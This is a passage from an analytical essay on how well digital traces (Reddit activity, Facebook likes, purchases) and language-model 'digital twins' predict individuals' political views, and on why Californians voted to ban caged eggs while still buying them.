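*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to Reddit, a site of forums on particular subjects. In one forum for political jokes, users label themselves on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, usually after taking an online test. The researchers collected the labels of 91,000 users and up to 1,000 recent posts and 1,000 recent comments from each.

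They then tabulated the forums where each user had been active. To find out how much people reveal without discussing politics, they removed many of the most popular political forums. They compressed the rest to 500 components, fitted their models to 64% of the users, chose the settings with another 16%, and tested the models on the remaining 20%. The table shows their best results from forum activity alone. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows the reduction in errors from the baseline.

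| What the model had to predict | Accuracy | Baseline | AUC | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: left or right | 82.38% | 56.06% | 90.63% | 60% |
| Social: libertarian or authoritarian | 82.02% | 78.99% | 78.66% | 14% |
| Economic, with centrists | 57.65% | 36.63% | 76.51% | 33% |
| Social, with centrists | 55.94% | 52.84% | 67.31% | 7% |
| All nine combinations of the two scales | 34.82% | 20.81% | 74.61% | 18% |

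The abstract gives an "accuracy" of up to 90.63% for economic ideology, but this figure is the AUC in the first row. The accuracy was 82.38%, close to what the bell-curve calculation predicts. For social ideology, the abstract gives 83.09%, which is an accuracy and so isn't directly comparable with the 90.63%. It comes from a model that also used the text of people's comments, and the baseline for that model was 79.42%.

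The first two rows have almost the same accuracy, but the model learned far more about economic ideology. Nearly four fifths of the users in the second row were libertarians. A model optimized for accuracy would classify someone as authoritarian only if their record were almost four times as common among authoritarians as among libertarians, and few records are that distinctive.

Kitchener and colleagues say that the AUC of 78.66% can't be trusted because the groups are so unequal. This seems too strong, since the AUC doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. With groups of these sizes, the bell-curve calculation gives an accuracy of about 81% for an AUC of 79%, so the two figures are consistent. Forum activity contains some information about social ideology, but seldom enough to outweigh the presumption that a user of this forum is a libertarian.

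Leaving out the centrists also made the task easier. They were about 35% of the users on the economic scale, and with them included, the model was wrong about more than 40% of users. The researchers justify the exclusion by saying that many self-described centrists may not be true centrists, and that in the compressed data they were scattered among the left and the right. Even if the researchers are right, someone trying to predict Marta's ideology can't exclude her as a centrist without already knowing that she is one. In Belgium, too, non-political Facebook likes are better for identifying people on the left or the right than people in the center.

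The forums where people were active predicted their ideology better than the words they wrote. The best text-only model reached 73.21% in distinguishing left from right, against a baseline of 54.07%. But the comparison favored the forums, because the text models used at most 100 comments per person, while the forum data drew on up to 2,000 posts and comments. The text models also relied on simple methods, such as counting words, and most of the comments didn't state political values.

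A model needs a fairly long record to predict ideology well. The researchers took about 7,000 people who had been active in at least 200 forums and gave the model only a random selection of each person's forums. Ten forums were too few to distinguish left-leaning users from right-leaning ones. The model passed 80% accuracy at about 80 forums and reached 81.5% at 100. Most people leave shorter records on Reddit than these users did, though a platform or a phone company may have much more data about them.

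### Why ordinary interests carry political information

Some patterns on Reddit are easy to understand. Libertarians, especially those on the economic right, were the most active in the Bitcoin forum, and people on the right were more active in a forum about risky stock trades. It is less obvious why people on the economic left posted more in forums about mental illness, or why authoritarians seemed less interested in movies, video games and sport.

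Right-wing authoritarians contributed the largest share of comments in a Reddit forum devoted to denouncing prejudice. After a brief look, Kitchener and his co-authors suspected that members of that forum had criticized the political joke forum, and that some conservatives had come to argue with them. A model fitted to labeled users can handle this correctly, because it relies on the correlation between ideology and commenting there, whatever the reason for it. Someone who had only the comment counts and treated activity as approval might conclude that these users campaigned against prejudice.

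Most everyday interests are only weakly related to politics. *What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey with the Facebook likes of 1,230 Americans. It estimated each page's ideology from the people who liked it, then compared the pages liked by liberals with those liked by conservatives. Its measure of overlap runs from 0, when the two distributions have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

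| Type of page | Overlap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|
| Politics | 0.15 |
| Partisan news | 0.24 |
| Other news | 0.36 |
| Lifestyle | 0.75 |

If two groups are equally large, the best possible guess from that measure alone is right 62.5% of the time when the overlap is 0.75 and 92.5% of the time when it is 0.15. The researchers also scored how one-sided each page's audience was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.22 for political pages and 0.12 for pages about identity and religion, but only 0.04 for food, shopping and cars. They could study only pages with at least 30 fans in their sample, so they may have missed small pages that divide people more.

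Many weak signals can add up to a good prediction. Suppose half of a sample is left-wing and half is right-wing, and left-wing people are 1.1 times as likely as right-wing people to like each of 50 pages. One Like raises the probability that a person is left-wing from 50% to only 52%. But if each Like is independent of the others, the odds that someone who likes all 50 pages is left-wing are 117 to 1. If she likes 30 of these pages and 20 that lean equally far to the right, the odds fall to 2.6 to 1. Real Likes aren't independent. A person who likes one country singer will probably like another, so each further Like usually adds less than this calculation suggests.

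These correlations have several possible causes. Kitchener and his co-authors emphasize personality, which may influence both a person's hobbies and her politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, also mention geography, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and chance in which group took up a habit first. If Marta moved to a city and started going to the same cafés as her neighbors, a model might correctly guess that she votes as they do without using anything she would give as a reason for her vote.

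The prediction also works better for some people. Praet and colleagues found that people with stronger ideological views and more interest in political news tended to like pages with more one-sided audiences, including pages that weren't about politics. So if Marta rarely thinks about politics, her interests may be less useful for predicting her political views.

### Likes for politicians

A like for a politician is much closer to a statement of political views. Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017), in *Parsimonious data*, tried to predict which of nine parties Danish voters would choose. They surveyed 3,050 people and matched some of them to their public likes on posts by parties and politicians. The main sample was 659 people who had liked at least one such post and would vote for a party in parliament.

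| What the model used | Right party | Right side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on background, values and issues | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Latest political like only | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes over two years | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| The same, for people with at least seven likes | 70.8% | 96% |

A single recent like thus predicted slightly better than a survey covering 19 kinds of information about a person. Adding the survey answers to the full history of likes raised the accuracy only to 62.0%, an increase within the margin of error. The researchers compared their results with a chance level of one in nine, or 11%. Always guessing the largest party would have been a harder baseline to beat.

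This is good evidence that traces can outperform some survey questions, but the survey model didn't include people's answers about which party they would vote for. The researchers used those answers to check the predictions, so the result gives no reason to think that likes are better than asking people directly how they would vote.

The accuracy also depended on leaving out people who had few political likes or had spread them across parties. Among the 153 people who had at least seven political likes and had given at least 80% of them to one party, guessing that party was right 91% of the time. The researchers found political likes from 1.3 million Danes, or 23% of the population, so the method had no data on everyone else.

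Researchers can also use likes to predict an election result without being right about each voter, because some of the errors cancel out. In *Using Facebook data to predict the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Chang, Chiang and Lin (2021) estimated support for the candidates in each state from 19 billion likes on posts by 2,000 popular American pages, assuming that people would vote for the candidate closest to their own ideology. Their estimates correctly showed Donald Trump winning the electoral college and Hillary Clinton the popular vote. Polls, which ask a sample of voters directly, still generally came closer to the actual vote shares, although they often overestimated Clinton's support in right-leaning states.

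### Language models that read ordinary conversation

The models described so far needed training data from people whose politics were already known. A large language model can guess a person's politics without such data because it has learned many associations between words and politics from its training text. Lee and colleagues tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on posts from Reddit and from Debate.org, a site where people argued for and against a proposition.

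The 3,511 debaters from Debate.org listed themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Reddit has no field for party, so the researchers sampled 1,000 people each from a conservative forum and a Democratic one, choosing only people whose average comment score there was not negative. They then collected up to 100 recent comments per person and excluded any comments posted in the two forums used for labeling.

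GPT-4o guessed the party of each text's author and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. A text was one side of a debate, or all of a person's comments in one Reddit forum. For each person, the researchers took the majority guess among the texts with the highest confidence rating. They scored the results with F1, averaged over both parties. For Republicans, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people labeled Republican who were Republicans) and recall (the share of Republicans who were labeled Republican). Random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

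| GPT-4o on texts not classified as political | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a person's texts combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Combined, after stricter removal of political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |

Combining texts helped more on Reddit. Debates about religion, science and health were more informative than texts about sport, music or fashion. GPT-4o was also confident about texts that contained "abortion" or "minimum wage", terms that both sides used about equally often, so it must have used the context as well as words that one party uses more than the other.

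Some of the supposedly general conversation was quite political. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the Reddit forums by subject from their descriptions and counted everything outside the "Politics" category as general, including forums called FOXNEWS, climateskeptics and MarchAgainstNazis. For the stricter test, they trained another program to recognize political text and removed whatever it flagged. They ran this test on only half of the data, so the removal may not fully explain the lower scores. Both scores remained well above chance.

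The labels are a more serious limitation. Everyone in the Reddit sample had taken part in a partisan forum and been reasonably well received there, and everyone in the Debate.org sample had chosen to disclose a party. These people probably talk more like members of their party than the average voter does, even about cars or health. The samples also leave out people who support neither party. Suppose a model is right about 85% of committed partisans but 55% of people who lean slightly one way. If 40% of the population is committed and the rest lean slightly, the model's overall accuracy is 67%, but a test on committed partisans alone would show 85%.

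Errors in the labels have the opposite effect, since a model that is right about a mislabeled person gets marked wrong. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessed which side each writer was on. Their guesses matched the labels 85% of the time on average, and their majority verdict matched 92% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have come from ambiguous comments, and some from people who post in a partisan forum but may not belong to the party.

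These tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and companies have released much stronger models since. Those models could probably infer more from the same posts, so the scores aren't an upper limit. Lee and his co-authors also point out that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on. If GPT-4o's training data included some of the debates together with their writers' profiles, its score could be too high. No model can infer a person's party from posts that a Democrat and a Republican would have been equally likely to write.

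### What purchases add

Marta's loyalty card records purchases, whereas most of this research concerns likes and posts. Kosinski et al. and Kitchener et al. both expect purchase histories to be similarly revealing, but neither group tested this. Marta's friends can see her Likes, so she may use them partly to show what kind of person she is, but her choice of eggs is mostly private and depends on her budget. A conservative and a socialist who are both short of money may well buy the same things.

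In *Coming Apart?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica measured the cultural distance between two groups by how well an algorithm could infer a person's group from her purchases, media use, time use, or social attitudes. Over several decades, American liberals and conservatives moved apart in their social attitudes, but the distance between them in consumer behavior stayed about the same. Data on their purchases alone would not have revealed the growing disagreement.

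Purchases can be very informative about a trait that changes what a person needs. Kosinski and his co-authors mention an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant, so that it could time its offers to them. A change of ideology usually doesn't change what groceries a person buys, although it might if they became a vegetarian or joined a boycott.

The political meaning of a purchase can also change. Lee and his co-authors name Tesla as a brand that has become politicized, and cite research by the economist Kenneth Gillingham and others on how the partisanship of its chief executive, Elon Musk, affected sales. Someone who bought a Tesla to cut emissions before Musk became a partisan figure may still drive it with no sympathy for his politics. A model fitted to buyers from one period could therefore lead to wrong predictions about buyers from the other.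 Researchers would have to keep asking some owners about their politics to notice the change.

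## From an ideology to a view on an issue

Suppose a model has correctly labeled Marta as left-wing, and most people on the left support the egg ban. The label makes it more likely that she supports it too, but it doesn't show how she weighs the hens' welfare against the price of food. She may be on the left because she cares about wages, and worry that the ban would hit poor families hardest. Or she may never have thought about cages. Even if she does support the ban, she may have adopted her party's position without thinking about it, in which case the prediction would be correct but her support wouldn't be a considered judgment.

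### What a model loses between the label and the issue

A hypothetical example shows how much this step can reduce accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, half on the left and half on the right, and a model labels 82% of them correctly, about as many as the best Reddit model did for economic ideology. On the egg ban, 75% of voters on the left support it and 75% of those on the right oppose it. The model predicts that everyone it labels as left supports the ban and everyone it labels as right opposes it.

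| | Take their side's line | Depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled correctly | 615, predicted correctly | 205, predicted wrongly |
| Labeled wrongly | 135, predicted wrongly | 45, predicted correctly |

The model is right about 660 people, or 66% (0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.66), compared with an expected 500 from tossing a coin. The second term represents 45 people the model gets right by luck, because it put them on the wrong side and they disagree with their own side about eggs.

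The model is wrong about 18% of the people who follow their side and 82% of those who don't. A more accurate label would reduce the total number of errors but increase the number about dissenters. With a perfect label, the model would be right about all 750 people who follow their side and wrong about all 250 who don't. In a referendum, each of those 250 people could have recorded their own view by voting.

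The 66% figure holds only if mislabeled people are no more likely than others to disagree with their side. They may well be more likely to, since people with unusual opinions probably leave unusual records. If 80% of correctly labeled people agree with their side but only 52% of mislabeled people do, the overall share is still 75%, and the model is right 74% of the time.

### How closely opinions follow ideology

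Whether 75% is realistic depends on the issue, and political scientists have argued about the general pattern since the 1960s. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) studied what he called constraint, which is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He compared 1958 candidates for Congress with a sample of that year's electorate. The table gives average correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

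| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Some connections even ran in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to want the country more involved abroad, while members of the public who favored it leaned slightly toward isolationism. Someone who used the candidates' pattern to predict the public's views on this pair of issues would have done worse than someone who assumed no connection. Converse thought that very few people assemble political positions into packages, and that others learn what belongs in a package only if they follow politics closely.

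Converse rejected the idea that people's loosely connected opinions were real ones that each person combined in her own way, because their answers changed so much. When interviewers repeated a typical question after two years, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side as before, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. If some people never change their minds and everybody else flips a coin, this result would mean that 30% have a fixed view. Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, fit this pattern almost perfectly over three rounds of interviews. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

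He also found that people who brought up an issue without prompting had much more stable opinions about it. Different issues mattered to different people, so Marta could have a firm view about hens and none about housing. We couldn't tell from her ideology which issues she had firm views about.

Later researchers blamed part of this instability on the surveys. If each answer is a person's view plus random noise, averaging four answers reduces the variance of the noise to a quarter. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy, and found that the averages could be almost as stable as party loyalty. *Static stability and evolving constraint*, which analyzes American surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports that preferences were stable in all three periods, even among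 less sophisticated voters, and became more ideological over time. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 23% of the variation in answers to random error and 76% to real differences between respondents.

But averaging removes noise from any source, including respondents who make up a new answer each time. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, therefore looked for people whose answers stayed unstable after averaging. They used a survey that asked 475 Americans the same four economic questions in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between a person's positions in the two years was 0.43 with one question and 0.61 with the average of all four. With all four, it was 0.88 among people who knew which presidential candidate was further left on each question and 0.36 among those who didn't know this for any of them, although both groups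 answered the same questions.

This is good evidence that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Those who knew the parties' positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. Some of them may have adopted its positions, or they may have chosen the party because they already cared about the issue. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

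For predicting Marta's view of the ban, it matters less how this dispute ends than how much of a person's lasting opinion follows from ideology. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, estimated this from a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions in January 2014 and 513 of them answered again in late February. Their model divides each answer into three parts:

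answer = (weight of ideology on this issue × the person's ideology) + the person's own lasting view of the issue + instability.

On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation between answers, people's own lasting views for 42%, and instability for 45% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Even if we blamed all the instability on bad questions and excluded it, ideology would account for only a quarter of the remaining variation (14 of 56 percentage points).

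If opinions follow bell curves, we can convert this into a rate of correct guesses. Someone who knew each person's exact position between left and right would have a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(√0.25)/π, or two thirds, of correctly guessing which half of the population that person's lasting view on an average issue falls in. The 75% in the egg example is higher than this, and replacing it with two thirds would make the model with the 82% label right only 61% of the time. Adding a second ideological dimension, similar to the separate economic and social scales on Reddit, raised the share explained by ideology from 14% to 24%. By the same calculation, the best guess would then be right about 73% of the time.

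These averages hide large differences between issues. Opinions about Medicare, taxes and social security followed ideology most closely. Opinions about immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but ideology barely predicted them. Ideology also explained more of the variation among people who knew a lot about politics (23%) than among those who knew less (12%). Among state legislators it explained 55%, compared with 15% for ordinary citizens on the same questions. The survey is more than a decade old, and if ideological thinking has continued to increase, an ideological label may be more useful now.

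### Models built to answer as one person

A model can predict answers to particular questions directly, without using an ideological label. Researchers call the model a digital twin if it is built to answer as one particular person would. Nearly all published tests of digital twins give the model what people have said about themselves, so they don't show how well a twin would predict answers from purchases or clicks.

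In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested the idea on policy proposals. They are interested in software that could help citizens take part in many more decisions, perhaps by voting on their behalf. Their data came from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right.

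The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on those volunteers' descriptions of themselves, including their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from the same kind of description. The best one, Meta's LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, and three others about 70%. An older and much smaller model did no better than chance.

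For comparison, the researchers used a party-line rule, which assumes that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal of Lula's and one that wasn't in his program, the rule was right 71% of the time. Even during a polarized election, these volunteers departed from the party line in almost three choices out of ten. All six language models were right at least 80% of the time on these choices. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule makes no prediction, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

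The models had clearly learned something beyond party lines. But they had no data on the test volunteers' own choices, so two people with the same description got the same prediction. Much of the improvement could come from learning which proposals nearly everyone likes. A harder baseline to beat would be always picking the proposal that was more popular in the training half.

Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reprints this study and extends the method to political parties. It builds a model of each Swiss lawmaker from parliamentary records, then combines the models of a party's members to see whether their joint statements cover more of the party's internal disagreements than its official communications do. The parliamentary records are records of behavior, but lawmakers speak and vote to take a position, so these records are much closer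 to statements than Marta's receipts are. Lawmakers' opinions also follow ideology far more closely than the public's do, so a method that works for lawmakers may not work for Marta.

The best-known twins use long interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) built agents of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour conversations, so the input was again people's own statements. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the agents reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behavior. Agents that also had survey answers reached 0.86, and agents with only demographic information reached 0.74.

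Normalized accuracy compares the agent with the person's own consistency. If Marta repeats 80% of her answers when asked again, and her agent correctly predicts 60% of her answers, its normalized accuracy is 0.75. This adjustment is reasonable because an agent can hardly be expected to predict answers that Marta herself doesn't repeat. But a score of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of the predictions were correct, and giving the agent the interview instead of a few demographic facts raised the score by only 0.09.

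*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building twins from questionnaires. It covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In a first test, twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalization.

That looks less impressive when compared with what a model achieves knowing much less about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 gets 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers.

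| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, the hundreds of other answers improved the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how this is possible with an example of two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model with all the answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but the second ranks the two people in the right order.

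Even the improved correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also did worse than average on political questions. Changing the model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best. These tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not the stronger models released since.

The interview study by Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Park's team compared an agent's answers with one person's across many questions, whereas Peng's compared many people on one question. If nearly everyone approves of public libraries and disapproves of tax fraud, the answers of an agent that gives the typical response to both questions will correlate well with almost anyone's, even though the agent can't distinguish Marta from her neighbor. To find out whether a twin can predict Marta's view of the egg ban, we need to compare people on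 that question.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) comes a little closer to behavioral traces. It tests how well models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. Average errors were often low, but mainly because the models stayed close to the answers people give in general. GPT-4 made the most convincing predictions about individuals, though only for some traits. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that published research lacks digital twins built from data companies already hold, such as loyalty program records. Marta's supermarket card produces such records.

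### Right about the population, wrong about the person

A model may describe a population well even with very little information about any individual in it. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life and working conditions, among other things. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. In the main test, it had no traces or statements from the people in the sample and relied only on what it had learned from other text.

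Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, about 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned before answering. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time.

The model's advantage over another person doesn't require any knowledge of individuals. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first life in a pair and 20% the second. Two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either may belong to the minority. A predictor that always names the majority's choice is right 80% of the time.

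Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how common this was by assuming that people answer at random with probability p each time. The correlation between a person's first and second answers is then (1 − p)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so p is about 0.3. After removing this noise, they found that an average of 20% of people truly preferred the life that the majority rejected. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's choice in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. Its implied valuations of the 28 basic stories also closely followed people's.

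The researchers then gave the model each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another version the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, work and risk. Neither addition meaningfully improved the predictions. The researchers say their study cannot reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) goes further, with a model that uses no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys of a kind the model had seen in training, about 6% of its simulated answers would have to move to other options for their distribution to match the real one. In the Brazilian study, too, the language models were most useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation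 in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

As in the election forecast from Facebook likes, errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. In the egg example, 500 people support the ban, 375 on the left and 125 on the right. The model also predicts 500 supporters, because it puts 500 people on the left. Its total is right even though it is wrong about 340 people. That could be enough for a pollster, but if Marta is one of the 340, the view recorded under her name is the opposite of her own.

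The cancellation also depends on the two sides having equally many dissenters. Suppose 90% of the left and 40% of the right support the ban. Then 650 people are for it, but the model still predicts 500, a tie. The error comes from the rule, not the sample size, so applying the rule to a million people would still give 50%.

The twins that Peng and colleagues tested often erred in the same direction. Their answers were more trusting of others, more favorable to regulating fees, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the answers of the people they were supposed to imitate. Their average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical gap was about as large as the error we would expect from asking only ten randomly chosen people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 outcomes, so a simulated public would contain too few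 people with unusual views.

Accuracy also varied across the population. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The Brazilian models did better for college graduates, and better for people on the left than for conservatives or centrists, even after the researchers balanced the training data between the groups.

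## Why people vote against what they buy

A person can buy caged eggs every week and still vote to ban them. Many Californians did so in November 2018, when about 63% of voters approved Proposition 12. The law bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm is, and sets space requirements for pigs and veal calves. At the time, most eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. Economists use the term "vote-buy gap" for the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it.

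*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) mentions an earlier case from Michigan, where 64% of voters supported compulsory deposits on beer and soft drink containers in a 1976 referendum. At the time, returnable containers made up less than 15% of consumers' beer purchases and less than 25% of their soft drink purchases. California had also passed a weaker law on hen cages in 2008 with a similar majority, yet specialty eggs were only 3.8% of the national market in January 2010 (Bovay and Sumner, 2013).

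### Consumers and citizens

Sagoff (2007), an American philosopher, explains such conflicts in *The Economy of the Earth* by distinguishing two roles. A person acts as a consumer when she pursues what she wants for herself and her family, and as a citizen when she considers what the community ought to do. Sagoff once asked his students about a Disney plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would have gone to the resort, but nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to allow it. He admits to similar conflicts, such as buying drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to outlaw the bottles.

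Sagoff thinks economists are wrong to measure a citizen's view by what she would pay to see it put into practice. If Marta thinks battery cages are wrong, she holds a belief that other people can dispute with reasons, and her bank balance doesn't affect whether it is true.

Jon Elster made a related distinction in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). Shoppers may choose as they please as long as their choices affect mainly themselves, but people who support a law owe reasons to the others it affects. Elster expected public debate to change what people want, because someone who has to argue in terms of the common good may come to care about it. He thought a secret ballot with no discussion beforehand would still be too much like a market.

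In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment, a motive that can lead people to choose against their own welfare. If the thought of caged hens upsets Marta, her concern is sympathy, and she has a personal interest in a ban because it would make her feel better. If the hens don't upset her, but she thinks the cages are wrong and is willing to give something up to end them, she acts from commitment. Economists then can't reliably infer her welfare from her choices, since she may knowingly choose what is worse for her. Sen concludes that one ranking of options is not enough to describe such a person, who may also rank her possible rankings. Marta might rank cheap eggs first whenever she shops and still think it would be better to rank the hens' welfare first.

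Commitment can also affect shopping, as when people join a boycott, so Sen's distinction doesn't match Sagoff's. Marta's receipts would look the same whether she bought free-range eggs for their taste, out of sympathy or out of commitment.

Some critics doubt that people have two separate standpoints. Kopp, in *Environmental Economics: Not Dead but Thriving*, replies to Sagoff that people's preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society. Marta could then have a single set of preferences about both her grocery bill and the hens, and act differently in the shop than when she votes because she can achieve less there. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, agrees with many of Sagoff's arguments but describes the conflict as one between shared values, some of which concern consumption. A parent who buys the cheapest eggs may also be acting on a value, such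 as feeding the children well on a small income.

### How well purchases matched votes

The size of California's gap between votes and purchases depends on how researchers count eggs. Vukina and colleagues found that cage-free eggs made up 14% of all eggs sold in 2018. Across 18,837 precincts, the gap averaged 47 percentage points. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, used retail data from the same company but reported that cage-free eggs had 25% of the market and eggs with stricter labels, such as "pasture-raised", had another 5%.

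Neither study explains the difference. A likely reason is that Woolley could identify the housing type for only about half of the products. If 14 of every 100 eggs are cage-free and 44 of the others have no usable label, leaving out those 44 raises the cage-free share to 14 of 56, or 25%. The two studies also selected stores differently.

With either figure, purchases are a poor guide to votes. Suppose a machine predicts that everyone who buys caged eggs will vote against the ban and everyone else will vote for it. To make the prediction as accurate as possible, suppose also that everyone who avoids caged eggs votes for the ban, and that the share of eggs that are caged equals the share of voters who buy them.

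| Voters who avoid caged eggs | Caged-egg buyers who vote for the ban | Votes the machine predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 57% | 51% |
| 30% | 47% | 67% |

Always guessing "yes" would be right 63% of the time. The machine does worse than that with the lower figure and only four percentage points better with the higher one. Its accuracy is even lower if some people who avoid caged eggs voted against the ban.

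### What one shopper can change

A Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, roughly as many as one hen lays. By switching to cage-free eggs, she can get about one hen out of a cage, while the ban covers tens of millions. She might reasonably think that a small improvement is worth the extra money if it reaches all of those hens, but not if it reaches only one.

Vukina and colleagues put this into a simple model. Everyone buys a dozen eggs, and cage-free eggs cost d dollars more. Marta dislikes every dozen that anybody buys from caged hens, and it would be worth λ dollars to her to prevent one. In the shop, she can prevent only her own dozen, so she buys cage-free eggs if

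λ ≥ d.

When she votes, she considers her own dozen and those of the N other people who buy caged eggs. She supports the ban if

λ × (1 + N) ≥ d.

In California, the average price difference was $1.37. With 99 other buyers, Marta would need to value each dozen being cage-free at $1.37 to buy cage-free eggs, but at only 1.37 cents to support the ban. Anyone whose value falls between these amounts would buy caged eggs and vote to ban them, without any change in preferences.

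In a state with millions of buyers, the second threshold is nearly zero. The model then implies that everyone who cares about the hens at all supports the ban. That is hard to believe, since some opponents probably care about both the hens and poor families' grocery bills. Vukina and colleagues found that the gap was larger in precincts where cage-free eggs cost more. This fits their model but is weak evidence for it, because higher prices discourage people from buying cage-free eggs, which widens the gap whatever the reason for their votes.

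### Putting a price on the collective result

Woolley tries to measure how much voters valued the collective result. Let V(f, c, A) be the value to a person, in dollars, of eating f cage-free and c caged eggs when the general state of animal welfare is A. Without the law, she eats f₀ and c₀, and animal welfare is A₀. With the law, she eats f₁ cage-free eggs and no caged ones, and animal welfare is A₁. Before she counts the change in her grocery bill, the law is worth

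total value = V(f₁, 0, A₁) − V(f₀, c₀, A₀).

Woolley then adds and subtracts V(f₁, 0, A₀), the value of eating only cage-free eggs while hens in general are no better off:

total value = [V(f₁, 0, A₀) − V(f₀, c₀, A₀)] + [V(f₁, 0, A₁) − V(f₁, 0, A₀)].

The first bracket is the private value of the change in her own diet. The second is the value of the change in how hens live, which she can't bring about by shopping. The two always add up to the total because the extra term cancels out, but the claim that purchases measure the first bracket and votes measure the total could be wrong.

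Marta takes what everyone else buys as given when she shops, but her vote helps decide for everyone. Her private value from a purchase can include the satisfaction of doing the right thing, so Woolley's formula doesn't separate taste from ethics.

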